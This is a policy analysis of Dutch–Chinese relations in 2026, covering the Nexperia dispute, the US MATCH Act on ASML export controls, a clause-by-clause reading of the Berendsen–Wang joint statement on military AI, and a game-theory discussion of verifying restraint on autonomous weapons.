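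In February 2026 the court kept its measures in place and ordered an investigation. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the court found that the company had mishandled a conflict of interest. It also saw signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without internal consultation "under the threat of upcoming sanctions". The court said that the minister's order played no role in its decision and that the shares still belonged to Wingtech's holding company.

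The Dutch government denies that it acted under American pressure, DutchNews (2026) reported. Its denial can be reconciled with the Chinese suspicion. If Zhang was moving technology out of Europe, the Dutch government had its own reason to act. But the threat of American sanctions may have led Zhang to move it, so American policy could have helped cause the intervention even if nobody in Washington asked for it.

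By 2026 Nexperia was effectively two companies. The Chinese arm accused headquarters of cutting off its wafer supply, and headquarters accused the Chinese arm of ignoring instructions. In August a court in Dongguan, in southern China, froze Nexperia assets worth 2.14 billion yuan. In early November Nexperia began a $2 billion lawsuit in Amsterdam against Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese entities, alleging that they had built a separate supply chain, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

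On 11 November the Amsterdam court allowed the managers it had appointed to look for outside investors and barred Wingtech from obstructing them. It also ordered Wingtech to withdraw two claims in Dongguan within seven days. In one, Wingtech had demanded all of Nexperia's shares free of charge if the Dutch investigation continued. Most of the obligations carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total, according to Wingtech's account in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

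Wingtech said on 16 November that it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China. It also says the managers proposed a split in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would control the rest. The managers deny that they are currently preparing a division or the sale of a majority stake. TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026) reports that Stefan Tilger, Nexperia's interim chief executive, said the day before the ruling that the two halves could still reunite. That does not look likely soon, because courts in two countries have issued conflicting orders.

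### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act is a bill in the US Congress to make allied countries match American export controls on chipmaking equipment. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 2 April 2026, and Pete Ricketts, also a Republican, introduced a Senate version on 13 April. Both versions had Democratic co-sponsors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version on 22 April by 36 votes to 8.

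Under the committee's text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), American officials would list "chokepoint" machines and the factories in China that make advanced chips. They would then press allies to do three things:

- control exports of the listed machines to the whole of China
- normally refuse licences for any relevant equipment going to the listed factories
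- require a licence for maintaining equipment in those factories

If an ally had not done all this within 240 days, the United States would apply its own controls to that ally's exports. The main legal basis would be the American technology inside foreign machines, and any amount of controlled American content would be enough. In 2019 the EUV machine contained too few American parts for the United States to block its sale, so Pompeo had to persuade the Dutch to do so. Under the new rule, the United States could have blocked the sale itself.

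An ally that adopted matching rules could be exempted from the American ones, but the United States would have to reimpose them if the ally weakened its rules, including by handling licence applications more leniently. Dutch officials would still decide on ASML's applications, but they could not approve many without risking American intervention. The Senate version gives allies only 150 days and covers every immersion DUV machine, the type that prints through a thin layer of water. Together with existing Dutch restrictions, it would cover most of the lithography machines ASML can sell.

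The bill's supporters say that China will not be able to make advanced AI chips without foreign machines for years. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a brief by an American advocacy group, says the bill would close the gap between American and allied controls. The restrictions on maintenance are probably the bill's most effective part. Chinese memory-chip makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but without ASML's maintenance their output of usable chips would decline within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

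The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States making rules for a Dutch company. Its foreign ministry says each state is responsible for its own security policy and export controls, and calls the attempt to apply American law abroad unacceptable. The government prefers to decide on licences case by case.

The economic objection is also serious. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that a full ban on maintenance in China could cut the company's revenue by 14–15% and its operating income by 16–17%. ASML would lose income that helps pay for research into its next machines. IO+ reports that, under decrees China adopted in 2026, a foreign company risks heavy penalties if it breaks a contract to obey another country's sanctions. ASML might therefore have to break either American or Chinese rules.

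Critics also expect the bill to speed up China's own production of chipmaking tools. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of their home market has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. If ASML withdrew its engineers, a Chinese competitor could hire its local staff and take its machines apart to study them. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, answers that Beijing will use the machines to build its own industry and push ASML out anyway. He may be right in the long run, but a few more years of sales would still be worth a lot to ASML, and China's dependence on the company during that time would give other governments some influence over China.

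Dutch politicians campaigned against the bill throughout November. Nicole Maes, an MP for the conservative VVD, called it "disastrous" for ASML and the Dutch economy. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that if Congress passed the bill, the Dutch government would ask the Trump administration not to enforce it. In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)).

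The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should coordinate their controls rather than impose them on one another, according to tv3.lt's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA* reports that the White House told the Europeans the bill was Congress's idea, and that Ricketts refused to soften it.

On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to add the bill to the annual defence bill. This was the last approval the bill's supporters needed from congressional leaders, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, but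 the vote might be over by then.

### Security measure or trade discrimination

The Dutch and American governments present the controls as a security measure that limits how many advanced chips China's armed forces can get. The Chinese government and state media describe the controls as discrimination against China that the United States imposed on the Netherlands. The Global Times commentary *What Shenzhen means for the Netherlands' chip policy toward China* urges the Dutch government not to let outside pressure dictate its policy. China had raised the same complaint in its papers and speeches to the UN on military AI.

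China is right that the United States put pressure on the Netherlands. American officials intervened before the 2019 decision and before the 2023 rule, and the Dutch rule of 2024 took over an American one. But a government can act under pressure and still believe the reason it gives. Pompeo's officials brought the Dutch government an intelligence assessment, which is a security argument even if it came from a powerful ally. Dutch resistance to the MATCH Act shows that the Netherlands does not accept every American demand.

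American policy gives the charge of discrimination some support. The United States let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Nvidia has since stopped those sales, but the decision to allow them is hard to reconcile with the claim that such chips are too dangerous for China to have. Supporters of the controls can answer that a chip is a single product, while a lithography machine can produce chips for many years.

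The MATCH Act itself also reflects commercial interests. The House text calls for a "level global playing field" and forbids any waiver that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied competitors. The security argument may still be valid, but besides keeping chipmaking machines out of China, the bill would protect American toolmakers from losing sales to ASML.

The Dutch controls up to 2024 are easier to defend on security grounds than the MATCH Act, because they covered the machines most useful for making advanced chips and allowed individual licences. Most DUV machines make ordinary chips. China produces about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, an older kind common in cars and consumer electronics, and could not expand that production without new machines. A rule that affects more of these chips has a weaker connection to China's armed forces.

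The existing controls have not stopped Chinese AI. Huawei's chips are on sale, and Global Times cites a report that Chinese chips completed the later stages of training for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, which would make it one of the largest. But the controls have made such chips scarcer and more expensive, which matters to an army that wants large numbers of them.

### Repairing relations in 2026

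Jetten's government took office in February 2026 and soon sought contact with Beijing. On 13 March Tom Berendsen, the new foreign minister, asked for a call with Wang Yi and described relations with China as among the Netherlands' most important. Wang welcomed the government's "positive signals" and hoped it would show independence, which in Chinese diplomacy with Europe usually means independence from the United States (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Wang Yi Has a Phone Call with Dutch Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen*, 2026). Jetten spoke with China's premier, Li Qiang, the same month. Later in March the two countries' trade ministers discussed Nexperia at a World Trade Organization meeting in Cameroon.

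Sjoerdsma visited Beijing in July, the first Dutch trade minister to do so since 2018. Seventeen executives came with him, including one from ASML but none from Nexperia, according to the South Korean newspaper Asia Today. On 7 July Sjoerdsma and the Chinese commerce minister, Wang Wentao, chaired a meeting of the countries' joint trade committee and set up a council of chief executives. According to the Chinese commerce ministry's *18th Session of the China-Netherlands Joint Economic and Trade Committee*, Wang asked for fair treatment of Chinese investors and a stable supply of semiconductors.

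A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson told Global Times that the ministers had also agreed to encourage companies to settle their disputes through consultation. The agreement had little visible effect on Nexperia and Wingtech, which were in court over billions of dollars four months later. The visit did more for relations between the two governments, and Sjoerdsma said afterwards that both wanted to move past a period of friction.

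On 5 November, Chinese and Dutch officials held the ninth meeting of their export control dialogue in Shenzhen. They agreed to strengthen communication and protect the stability of supply chains, including those for semiconductors, Global Times reported. The promise is standard. Chinese and EU officials said nearly the same after their export control talks in August, according to Fakti.bg's *China, EU reach agreement on supply chain*.

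The dialogue is most useful for practical problems. Dutch officials can explain which machines need a licence and warn of changes, and Chinese officials can do the same for their own controls. If Nexperia's customers are waiting for Chinese export permits, the Dutch side can ask about the delay. Slow and unclear licensing caused much of the harm to carmakers in October 2025, so regular contact between the officials in charge could prevent some of the damage next time.

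The larger decisions are made outside the dialogue. The Dutch government decides whether ASML gets a licence, and says it will do so independently. Courts in Amsterdam and Dongguan are dealing with Nexperia, and officials in Shenzhen could not overrule either court. Wang and Berendsen reaffirmed the dialogue in their statement of 25 November, but they could not promise that the Netherlands would continue to set the rules under discussion. If the MATCH Act passes, Dutch officials will have less to offer at the tenth meeting, because the United States will already have decided many of China's requests.

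## The Beijing visit and the statement, clause by clause

Tom Berendsen arrived in China on Monday 23 November 2026, two days after the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons ended and while the MATCH Act was still before the US Congress. It was his first visit there as foreign minister. Before he left on Wednesday, he and Wang Yi issued a statement of nine short paragraphs, with one sentence on military AI.

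### Shenzhen and Beijing

Berendsen started in Shenzhen, where Chinese and Dutch officials had held their export control dialogue earlier that month. According to Global Times, he visited the medical technology company Philips Respironics and the robotics company LimX Dynamics, and talked with Dutch entrepreneurs. In Beijing on Wednesday, he met Wang and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang.

China's foreign ministry presented the visit as a chance to build trust. On the first day its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, talked about agriculture, water and science but did not mention Nexperia or the restrictions on chip technology, as the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color noted in *El ministro neerlandés de Exteriores visita China en plena disputa* (2026). Two days later Wang was more specific. He asked for a "fair, transparent and predictable business environment" for Chinese companies in the Netherlands, according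 to Xinhua's *China ready to deepen practical cooperation with Netherlands* (2026), an apparent reference to the past year of litigation over Nexperia. He also hoped that Europe would remain open while pursuing strategic autonomy, meaning less dependence on other powers. Ding asked for stable and unobstructed supply chains, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier urges joint efforts with Netherlands* (2026).

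Berendsen's main concern was a bill in the US Congress. "The MATCH Act must not be adopted, that is the most important thing," he told reporters after the talks, according to Nieuws.nl's *Berendsen bespreekt mogelijke nieuwe VS-restricties ASML in China*. This was an odd priority for a visit to Beijing, since China can't vote on the bill and its objections would probably only encourage the bill's supporters. But Berendsen could show his hosts that the Dutch government did not want the bill. He also stressed that the Netherlands decides its own export controls. Wang could take this as a promise to resist American pressure, although it applied to Chinese pressure as well.

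### What each side left out of its account

The Chinese readout, the official account that a government publishes after a meeting, contains almost no disagreement. Berendsen wrote on X that he had told Ding of his concern about China's role in allowing Russia's war against Ukraine to continue, and about trade between China and the EU, according to Ukrinform's *Глава МЗС Нідерландів під час візиту до Китаю говорив про війну РФ проти України* (2026). In its report on the same meeting, Xinhua left out both complaints and wrote that Berendsen had congratulated China on hosting the APEC summit of Pacific economies and promised to handle differences through dialogue.

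Neither complaint was new. In June the Chinese embassy had protested against the Dutch government's security strategy, arguing that nobody should interfere in China's "normal exchanges and cooperation" with other countries (Global Times' *Chinese embassy in Netherlands expresses strong dissatisfaction over false allegations*). The EU's main trade worry is China's surplus of about €1 billion a day. Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma wil ruzies met China beëindigen tijdens missie* reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, raised this on his visit in July and compared relations between the two countries to a bumper-car ride.

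The Chinese side gave more space to Taiwan. Wang called it one of China's core interests and said he hoped the Netherlands would honour the "one-China principle" through concrete actions. Berendsen replied that the Dutch government's "one-China policy" would not change. World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理* also quotes him as saying the Netherlands fully understood how important and sensitive the question was for China. That goes further than anything about Taiwan in the joint statement.

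Military AI hardly appears in either side's account of the talks. The longer Chinese readout, in HK01's *王毅同荷蘭外交大臣會談* (2026), mentions AI once, as a field for "close cooperation" alongside climate change. Berendsen's reported remarks to the press were about chips. Officials had probably settled the sentence on military AI before the ministers met, as they usually do with such texts. There is no sign that Wang and Berendsen discussed it at length.

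### A political commitment in two languages

The statement is a political commitment, not a legally binding agreement. A text binds governments under international law if they intended it to, whatever they call it, so the wording is better evidence than the title. The statement doesn't use "shall" for what either government will do, and it has no provisions on when it takes effect or how to resolve a dispute about it. Berendsen also didn't have to submit it to the Dutch parliament, whose approval most treaties need under the Dutch constitution.

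Both governments published the text on the day of the talks, the Netherlands in English and China in Chinese. Treaties in more than one language normally specify which version prevails, or that all are equally valid. The ministers included no such clause, so each government can rely on its own version. The two versions mostly match. The English version refers to export control "consultations", while Xinhua has a "dialogue", the established name for the same meetings. The Dutch government wants to make the UN "fit-for-purpose", which implies that it currently isn't, while the Chinese wording is that the UN should carry out its duties effectively. The difference that could matter most is in the arms control passage, where the Chinese version covers only nuclear non-proliferation.

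### What had changed since May 2025

Much of the statement repeats sentences from the six-point consensus that Wang reached with Caspar Veldkamp, Berendsen's predecessor, in Beijing on 22 May 2025. The table compares the 2026 text with the English version of the consensus that the Dutch government published.

| Subject | May 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fields of cooperation | Trade, science and technology, agriculture, water | Also climate and energy, culture, healthcare and sports |
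| Taiwan | No mention | The Netherlands reaffirms its One China Policy |
| Semiconductors | The ministers "agreed to maintain" close contact | They "recognize the importance of maintaining" it |
| Export controls | No mention | Both reaffirm the importance of the consultations |
| World trade | Support for free trade and the World Trade Organization (WTO) | Also a call for comprehensive WTO reform |
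| United Nations | Support for the Charter, international law and human rights | The same, plus reforming and improving global governance |
| New consultations | None | On multilateral affairs, and on arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation |
| AI | No mention | One paragraph, including one sentence on military AI |
| Climate | References to the best available science and different national circumstances | Neither reference; the UN climate treaties are the "main channel" |
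| Equality | For all, "especially for women and girls" | For all, with no mention of women and girls |

The Chinese version of the 2025 consensus does not include AI either, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the Netherlands Reach Six Common Understandings During Foreign Ministers' Talks* (2025). The whole AI paragraph was therefore new in 2026, as were both sets of consultations.

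### Chips and export controls

The promise on semiconductors became weaker. In 2025 the ministers agreed to keep in close contact, but in 2026 they only recognised that close contact is important. The Chinese texts changed in the same way, so the difference does not come from translation. The Dutch government had issued its order against Nexperia four months after the 2025 promise, and repeating that promise unchanged might have looked hollow. The ministers did add "opportunities" to a sentence that had previously mentioned only "concerns".

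The reference to export controls was new in the text, but China had raised the subject in earlier talks. After the 2025 meeting, reporters asked Veldkamp whether China had requested looser restrictions. "Of course, always, that is in their interest," he answered, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Minister: China vraagt Nederland om versoepeling export chips*. He added that national security and independent decisions on licences remained in the Dutch interest. Berendsen took nearly the same position 18 months later.

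China now has a written acknowledgement that Dutch export controls are a proper subject for the two governments to discuss. The Netherlands conceded little, since the two governments had already held nine meetings of the dialogue. Reaffirming the dialogue's importance does not oblige Dutch officials to approve the export of any machine or to set a date for the tenth meeting.

### Taiwan, trade, the UN, climate and equality

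Only the sentence on Taiwan commits one side and not the other. Beijing's one-China principle includes the claim that Taiwan is part of China. A one-China policy is a government's own position on the matter, and European governments generally combine it with unofficial ties to Taiwan. The Dutch version refers to "its" One China Policy, which makes clear whose position it is. The Chinese version also uses "policy" rather than "principle", but omits "its". Wang did not get the stronger word, "principle", into the joint text, so he used it in his own remarks.

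On trade, Berendsen and Wang called for "meaningful, necessary and comprehensive reform" of the WTO but didn't name anything to reform. Dutch officials can read "fair competition" as a reference to Chinese subsidies, and Chinese officials can apply it to export controls. The sentence fits both complaints, so it doesn't bring the two governments closer on either.

Most of the UN paragraph repeats the 2025 statement, including the three pillars of peace and security, development and human rights. The added wording about improving global governance resembles the language of Xi Jinping's Global Governance Initiative, which China launched between the two statements. The ministers did not name the initiative, so the Netherlands has not endorsed it.

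In the climate paragraph, the ministers dropped the reference to different national circumstances, a phrase that developing countries, including China, use to argue that they should not have to cut emissions as fast as rich ones. They also dropped "based on the best available science", so neither side clearly gained. It is harder to explain why the equality paragraph no longer mentions women and girls. In 2025 the ministers had linked that paragraph to an international conference in Beijing later that year. They may have dropped the mention of women and girls only because they were removing the reference to the conference, but the new promise is still narrower.

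### The AI paragraph, verb by verb

Elsewhere in the statement, the ministers "agreed" to do things. They did not use that verb in the AI paragraph, which has three sentences.

In the opening sentence, China and the Netherlands "recognize the need" for international cooperation on AI and for addressing its opportunities and risks. This wording doesn't commit either government to act on that need or to cooperate with the other, although the Chinese readout presented it as close cooperation between the two. China may still find the sentence useful, because its officials can ask why the Netherlands withholds the machines that make AI chips if it accepts that cooperation on AI is necessary. Dutch officials can answer that the sentence does not mention trade.

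In the sentence on military AI, the two governments support "enhancing multilateral governance" of military applications and support the UN in "fulfilling its due role". A vote against the next Dutch–South Korean resolution, like the American vote in 2025, would clearly contradict that support. An abstention might not, and neither would an attempt to weaken the resolution before the vote. China and the Netherlands have both voted for these resolutions so far, so neither has to change its behaviour.

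The two halves of the sentence suit different governments. "Multilateral" governance can take place outside the UN, so the Netherlands can continue with the REAIM summits, whose latest declaration it endorsed and China did not. China got its standard phrase about the UN. The word "due" doesn't specify how large the UN's role should be, so the phrase is acceptable both to a Dutch diplomat who sees the UN as one forum among several and to a Chinese diplomat who wants it at the centre. The grammar also leaves open whether the phrase concerns military AI or AI in general.

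In the last sentence, the ministers "note each other's contributions" to discussions on AI development and safety, and "welcome further exchange on this topic". The UN General Assembly has declared that "notes" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The wording therefore does not express Dutch approval of China's proposals on AI, or Chinese approval of the summits that China twice declined to support. "Welcome" is friendlier, but it does not oblige either side to propose a meeting.

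It is also unclear whether "this topic" includes military AI, which appears in the previous sentence. On a strict reading it does not, and the ministers attached no follow-up to the sentence on military AI. But the Chinese word for "safety" here, *anquan*, also means "security", so Chinese officials could bring in cyberattacks or military matters. The English wording sounds more like an offer of talks about testing civilian models.

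### "International rules" in the press

Some newspapers overstated the sentence. El Balad, summarising the South China Morning Post, opened by reporting that China and the Netherlands had agreed on the need for international rules on the military use of AI. Its next paragraph gave the actual wording, which is about governance. World Journal overstated the sentence further, and in a different way, with a headline about the two countries' willingness to cooperate in developing AI. UDN's headline, that both sides recognised the need for international cooperation on AI, was accurate.

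Governance can include rules for armies, such as a requirement that an officer be able to recall a weapon, but it can also consist of meetings, reports and voluntary principles. Wang and Berendsen named no rule, set no date and chose no forum apart from the UN in general. They did not mention the structured dialogue linked to the new resolution, or the two years of work that the Geneva conference had approved four days earlier on an instrument on autonomous weapons. They also left out human control, which both governments support in some form.

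The Dutch government had been more ambitious on its own in 2024, when it wanted norms that countries "must follow". The word "governance" was easier for China to accept. According to Geopolitechs, China's representative in A Coruña had already promised to contribute to the "global governance of military artificial intelligence".

### Two new sets of consultations

The ministers made firmer promises at the end of the UN paragraph. They "agreed to hold structural bilateral consultations on multilateral affairs" and also to hold consultations on arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation. "Structural" is probably a literal translation of the Dutch *structureel*, which here means regular or permanent. In the Chinese version, the two sides establish a consultation mechanism, which amounts to the same thing.

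Neither version uses a word like "structural" or "mechanism" for the talks on arms control, so one meeting would be enough to keep that promise. The ministers also gave no date, level or agenda for either set of talks.

The arms control talks could still do more for military AI than the sentence in the statement that mentions it, because of who would attend. China's foreign ministry assigned the A Coruña summit to an official from its arms control department, and the same department would presumably meet the Dutch. The natural Dutch participants are the disarmament diplomats who work on the UN resolutions and the Geneva talks. These people draft and negotiate the texts. Before the next First Committee session, for example, the Dutch could show their Chinese counterparts a draft and ask which sentence would keep China from voting for it. They could also ask why China refused the Blueprint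 in Seoul, which it has never fully explained in public.

China has signalled some interest in such talks. In September its defence minister, Dong Jun, urged countries to "actively engage in security dialogues" on AI, outer space and the deep sea, according to Business Standard's *China Defence Minister Dong Jun urges nations to step up AI oversight*. But Dong was addressing all countries, and a foreign ministry channel with the Netherlands might not include anyone from the Chinese armed forces. Without them, Dutch officials would learn China's diplomatic position but perhaps little about how its army uses AI.

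The English version omits the word "nuclear", which could lead to disagreement about what the statement covers. Non-proliferation in general also covers chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and often the export of civilian goods with military uses. Dutch diplomats could therefore cite the English text to ask about Chinese parts that reach Russian arms factories, and Chinese officials could cite the Chinese text to reply that the parts have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Military AI fits under "arms control" in both languages, so this difference should not keep it off the agenda.

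Such consultations can also produce very little. In February 2026 China held talks on strategic stability with Russia, a much closer partner. Sputnik's *China, Russia Reached Consensus on Multilateral Arms Control* (2026), citing Chinese state television, reported a broad consensus, but the only details it gave were promises to strengthen cooperation and defend existing treaties. If the first Chinese–Dutch meeting yields only similar promises, the new channel will have added little to the existing statement. A change in a draft resolution would be a better sign, as would a Chinese explanation of a vote that China had previously cast without one.

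### Reactions in China and the Netherlands

Huang Jing, a professor of international relations at Shanghai International Studies University, called the inclusion of the sentence on military AI a very positive signal. According to El Balad, Huang told the South China Morning Post that armies were already using AI in operations and that dialogue was necessary to stop this from getting out of control worldwide. The argument for dialogue is sound, but China most needs that dialogue with the United States. An accident with military AI is more likely to start a crisis between those two countries than between China and the Netherlands, and the Dutch can't negotiate on Washington's behalf.

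John Gong, the Beijing economist who had told the newspaper that Europe matters in AI governance, also said that Europe lacks the capital, skilled people and energy to build the most advanced systems, but that its governments don't want others to set the rules for AI without them. They have also grown more wary of decisions that Washington takes alone. This explains the Dutch interest in the subject better than the Dutch interest in a text with China, since the Netherlands also pursues the same aim with South Korea and Spain.

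Two other scholars commented to Global Times on the visit as a whole, and neither said much about AI. Cui Hongjian of Beijing Foreign Studies University thought the visit was "less about expanding brand-new cooperation initiatives" than about stabilising relations. Jian Junbo of Fudan University expected both cooperation and differences to continue, but saw a chance to ease trade friction between China and the EU. Wang had been warmer and spoke of working with the Netherlands and other "like-minded countries". The Dutch government would be unlikely to use that term for China, judging by its *International strategy for safe and responsible AI transition* (2026).

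In the Netherlands, criticism of the visit centred on human rights. On 4 December Stephan van Baarle, an MP for the party DENK, asked Berendsen how he had raised the subject, with whom, and what exactly he had said. In *Het bezoek van minister Berendsen aan China* (2026), he also asked about the treatment of Uyghurs, Tibetans and Christians. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region. Sjoerdsma had discussed allegations of forced labour there during his July visit, but this became widely known only in September, when The Hague Insider published *Dutch minister Sjoerdsma raised Uyghur forced labour concerns during China visit* (2026). Berendsen may have done the same without announcing it.

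During the debate on the foreign ministry's 2027 budget, MPs voted 106 to 44 for Van Baarle's motion asking the government to seek EU sanctions on Chinese officials responsible for the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, according to Haberler.com's *Hollanda Parlamentosu, Çinli yetkililere AB yaptırımı çağrısını 106 oyla kabul etti*. Berendsen's party, the CDA, voted in favour, as did Sjoerdsma's D66. If the government acts on the motion, it will test the two countries' newly improved relations much more than anything in the AI paragraph.

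No American or European official seems to have commented publicly on the AI paragraph in the ten days after its publication. Dutch MPs and ministers were arguing about the MATCH Act, with jobs and billions of euros at stake. They had little to argue about in the AI paragraph, since it commits neither army to anything new.

### Was AI the easy part?

The AI paragraph looks like an easy point of agreement in a visit about chips, and its wording supports this reading. It omits "responsible use" and a requirement that humans stay in control, which the Netherlands wanted, as well as China's request that countries renounce "absolute military advantage" and its complaint about barriers to technology. Both governments had already supported nearly everything that remained in New York. China's one gain was the phrase about the UN's due role, a small concession for the Netherlands, which had itself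 taken military AI to the UN.

But the two countries could have included the sentence just as easily in May 2025, when Wang and Veldkamp left AI out. By then, both had voted for the first resolution on military AI, and China had used the phrase about the UN's role in a paper on the subject a month earlier. Something must have given them more reason to include the sentence by November 2026.

Part of the reason may be that AI had become a bigger subject everywhere. The change in American policy probably mattered too. In May 2025 the United States had not yet voted against a Dutch–South Korean resolution, so a sentence supporting the UN would not have set anyone apart from Washington. By November 2026 such a sentence did, and China could issue it together with a NATO member. The Netherlands took a small risk, because it was about to ask the Trump administration for help against the MATCH Act.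 Berendsen must have thought that the risk was negligible or that the sentence was worth it.

The paragraph's general remarks on opportunities and risks may have been padding to make a trip about chips look broader. This harsher version of the view is less convincing for the arms control talks, which the ministers also added in 2026. Those talks will take up officials' time on both sides, and neither government needed them to discuss ASML or Nexperia, because the export control dialogue and the trade ministers' committee already existed for that.

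## What rules would have to restrain, and how compliance could be checked

On 19 November 2026, six days before the Beijing statement, the Dutch government launched a plan to expand the country's defence industry, partly through unmanned and autonomous systems. Tom Berendsen's foreign ministry was one of the four ministries behind the plan. China also says it will keep bringing AI into its armed forces. Any rule on military AI would therefore have to restrain armies that want more of it, and each government would need a way to tell whether the others were obeying.

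### What the Dutch armed forces use and plan to buy

The Dutch armed forces already depend on decision-support systems. In June 2026 the state secretary for defence, Derk Boswijk, told parliament that they were the backbone of every mission and an operational necessity (Ministerie van Defensie, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie*, 2026). The armed forces use software from Palantir, the American company that dominates this market, but plan to replace it with a European system whose core should be working by mid-2028.

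Until then, only screened Palantir employees with Dutch nationality may enter the network. All data stays in a Dutch-controlled cloud, and the company's staff take no part in operations or exercises. These safeguards protect the Netherlands from its supplier, but they don't cover how carefully an officer must check a target the software proposes, which a rule on human control would regulate. The ministry may have separate instructions on this, but Boswijk did not mention any.

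Dutch forces also use AI through NATO. The Maven Smart System grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that Google left after its employees protested and that Palantir then joined, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. NATO's version became fully operational on 22 June 2026 and may now run on classified networks and support real missions as well as exercises (Rozouvan, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, 2026). Ten days later, the Dutch MP Laurens Dassen proposed ending all use of Palantir within two years, including through NATO (Dassen, *Motie van het lid Dassen*, 2026).

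The largest change will be in drones. The government's defence white paper of June 2026 sets a target for unmanned systems to deliver more than half of the armed forces' "operational effects" within five years, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Defensie zet onbemande systemen centraal*. In July the defence ministry announced more than €150 million for long-range attack drones, which it will develop and build with Dutch companies from 2027 to 2031. It is also writing software for battlefield drones with the Dutch company Intelic, according to the Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de minister en staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026). But these figures don't show how many Dutch weapons will select targets themselves, because a soldier may fly an unmanned drone by radio and choose every target.

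The November plan aims to increase the defence industry's revenue by 40%, to €15 billion in 2030. The defence ministry is contributing €1.6 billion. Unmanned and autonomous systems are one of four priorities, alongside air and missile defence, data-based command, and the ability to keep fighting for a long time. Of the budget, €600 million will go towards building up networks of companies and expanding production, according to UA.News' *Netherlands unveils €1.6bn defense industry plan through 2030*. Berendsen said in the announcement, Rijksoverheid's *Nieuw programma moet innovatie en opschaling defensie-industrie versnellen* (2026), that companies also needed more export revenue and that the government would help them enter new markets.

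Dutch plans are well documented. Ministers have put dates and budgets in letters to parliament, and MPs can question them about any delay. Much less evidence is available on how soldiers use the software. None of these documents shows how many targets suggested by a program Dutch officers have accepted or rejected.

### What is known about the Chinese armed forces

China publishes far less. In its 2019 defence white paper, it described "intelligent warfare", in which AI plays a central part, as on the horizon. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, its armed forces displayed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and undersea craft. The white paper and the parade show that China takes the technology seriously, but a vehicle in a parade may be a prototype, and spectators can't tell whether its software works.

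Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Boswijk wants Dutch systems for much the same reason, and wrote that processing data fast gives a decisive lead over opponents. China has asked countries since 2021 not to seek "absolute" advantage, but its own army apparently wants such a lead too.

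The evidence on chips is also indirect, and it doesn't show how many the armed forces have or what they run on them. University laboratories that support the armed forces have been trying to get advanced Nvidia chips. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because China was building up its own supply. These accounts are compatible, since a laboratory may want the best foreign chip while the government steers large buyers towards Huawei.

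Outsiders also study Chinese tenders, patents and research papers. These are fairly good evidence of China's intentions but poor evidence of what its forces can do. A tender, for example, shows what a unit wanted to buy, but not whether the product worked or reached soldiers.

If the Dutch army broke the rules of any agreement, an MP or a journalist might well find out. China's army faces much less scrutiny of this kind, so without inspections the Dutch government would be taking the greater risk.

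### The prisoner's dilemma in numbers

In February 2026, Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, saw a "prisoner's dilemma" in military AI. In this standard problem from game theory, two governments can end up with a result that neither wants.

Suppose China and NATO each decide whether to build drones that nobody can recall after launch. "Restrain" means not building them, and "arm" means building them. The points in the table are invented, with China's listed first.

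| | NATO restrains | NATO arms |
|---|---|---|
| **China restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **China arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If NATO shows restraint, China gets 5 points by arming and 3 by showing restraint. If NATO arms, China gets 1 point by arming and 0 by showing restraint. China therefore does better by arming whatever NATO does, and the same is true for NATO. Both arm and get 1 point each, although they would each have got 3 if both had shown restraint.

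The result can change if they face the same choice every year. If each government values a year's points at 80% of the previous year's, because the future is uncertain, then each gets 3 + 2.4 + 1.92 and so on from an agreement that both keep, which adds up to 15. If China cheats, NATO finds out at the end of the year, and both then arm for good, China gets 5 points in the first year and 4 in total from later years. Its total is then 9, less than the 15 it would get by keeping the agreement.

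This depends on NATO finding out. If it never did, China would get 5 points every year, worth 25 in total. The next table shows the average value of cheating at different chances of detection.

| Chance of detection each year | Value of cheating | Value of keeping the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 15 |
| 10% | 19.3 | 15 |
| 25% | 15 | 15 |
| 50% | 11.7 | 15 |
| 100% | 9 | 15 |

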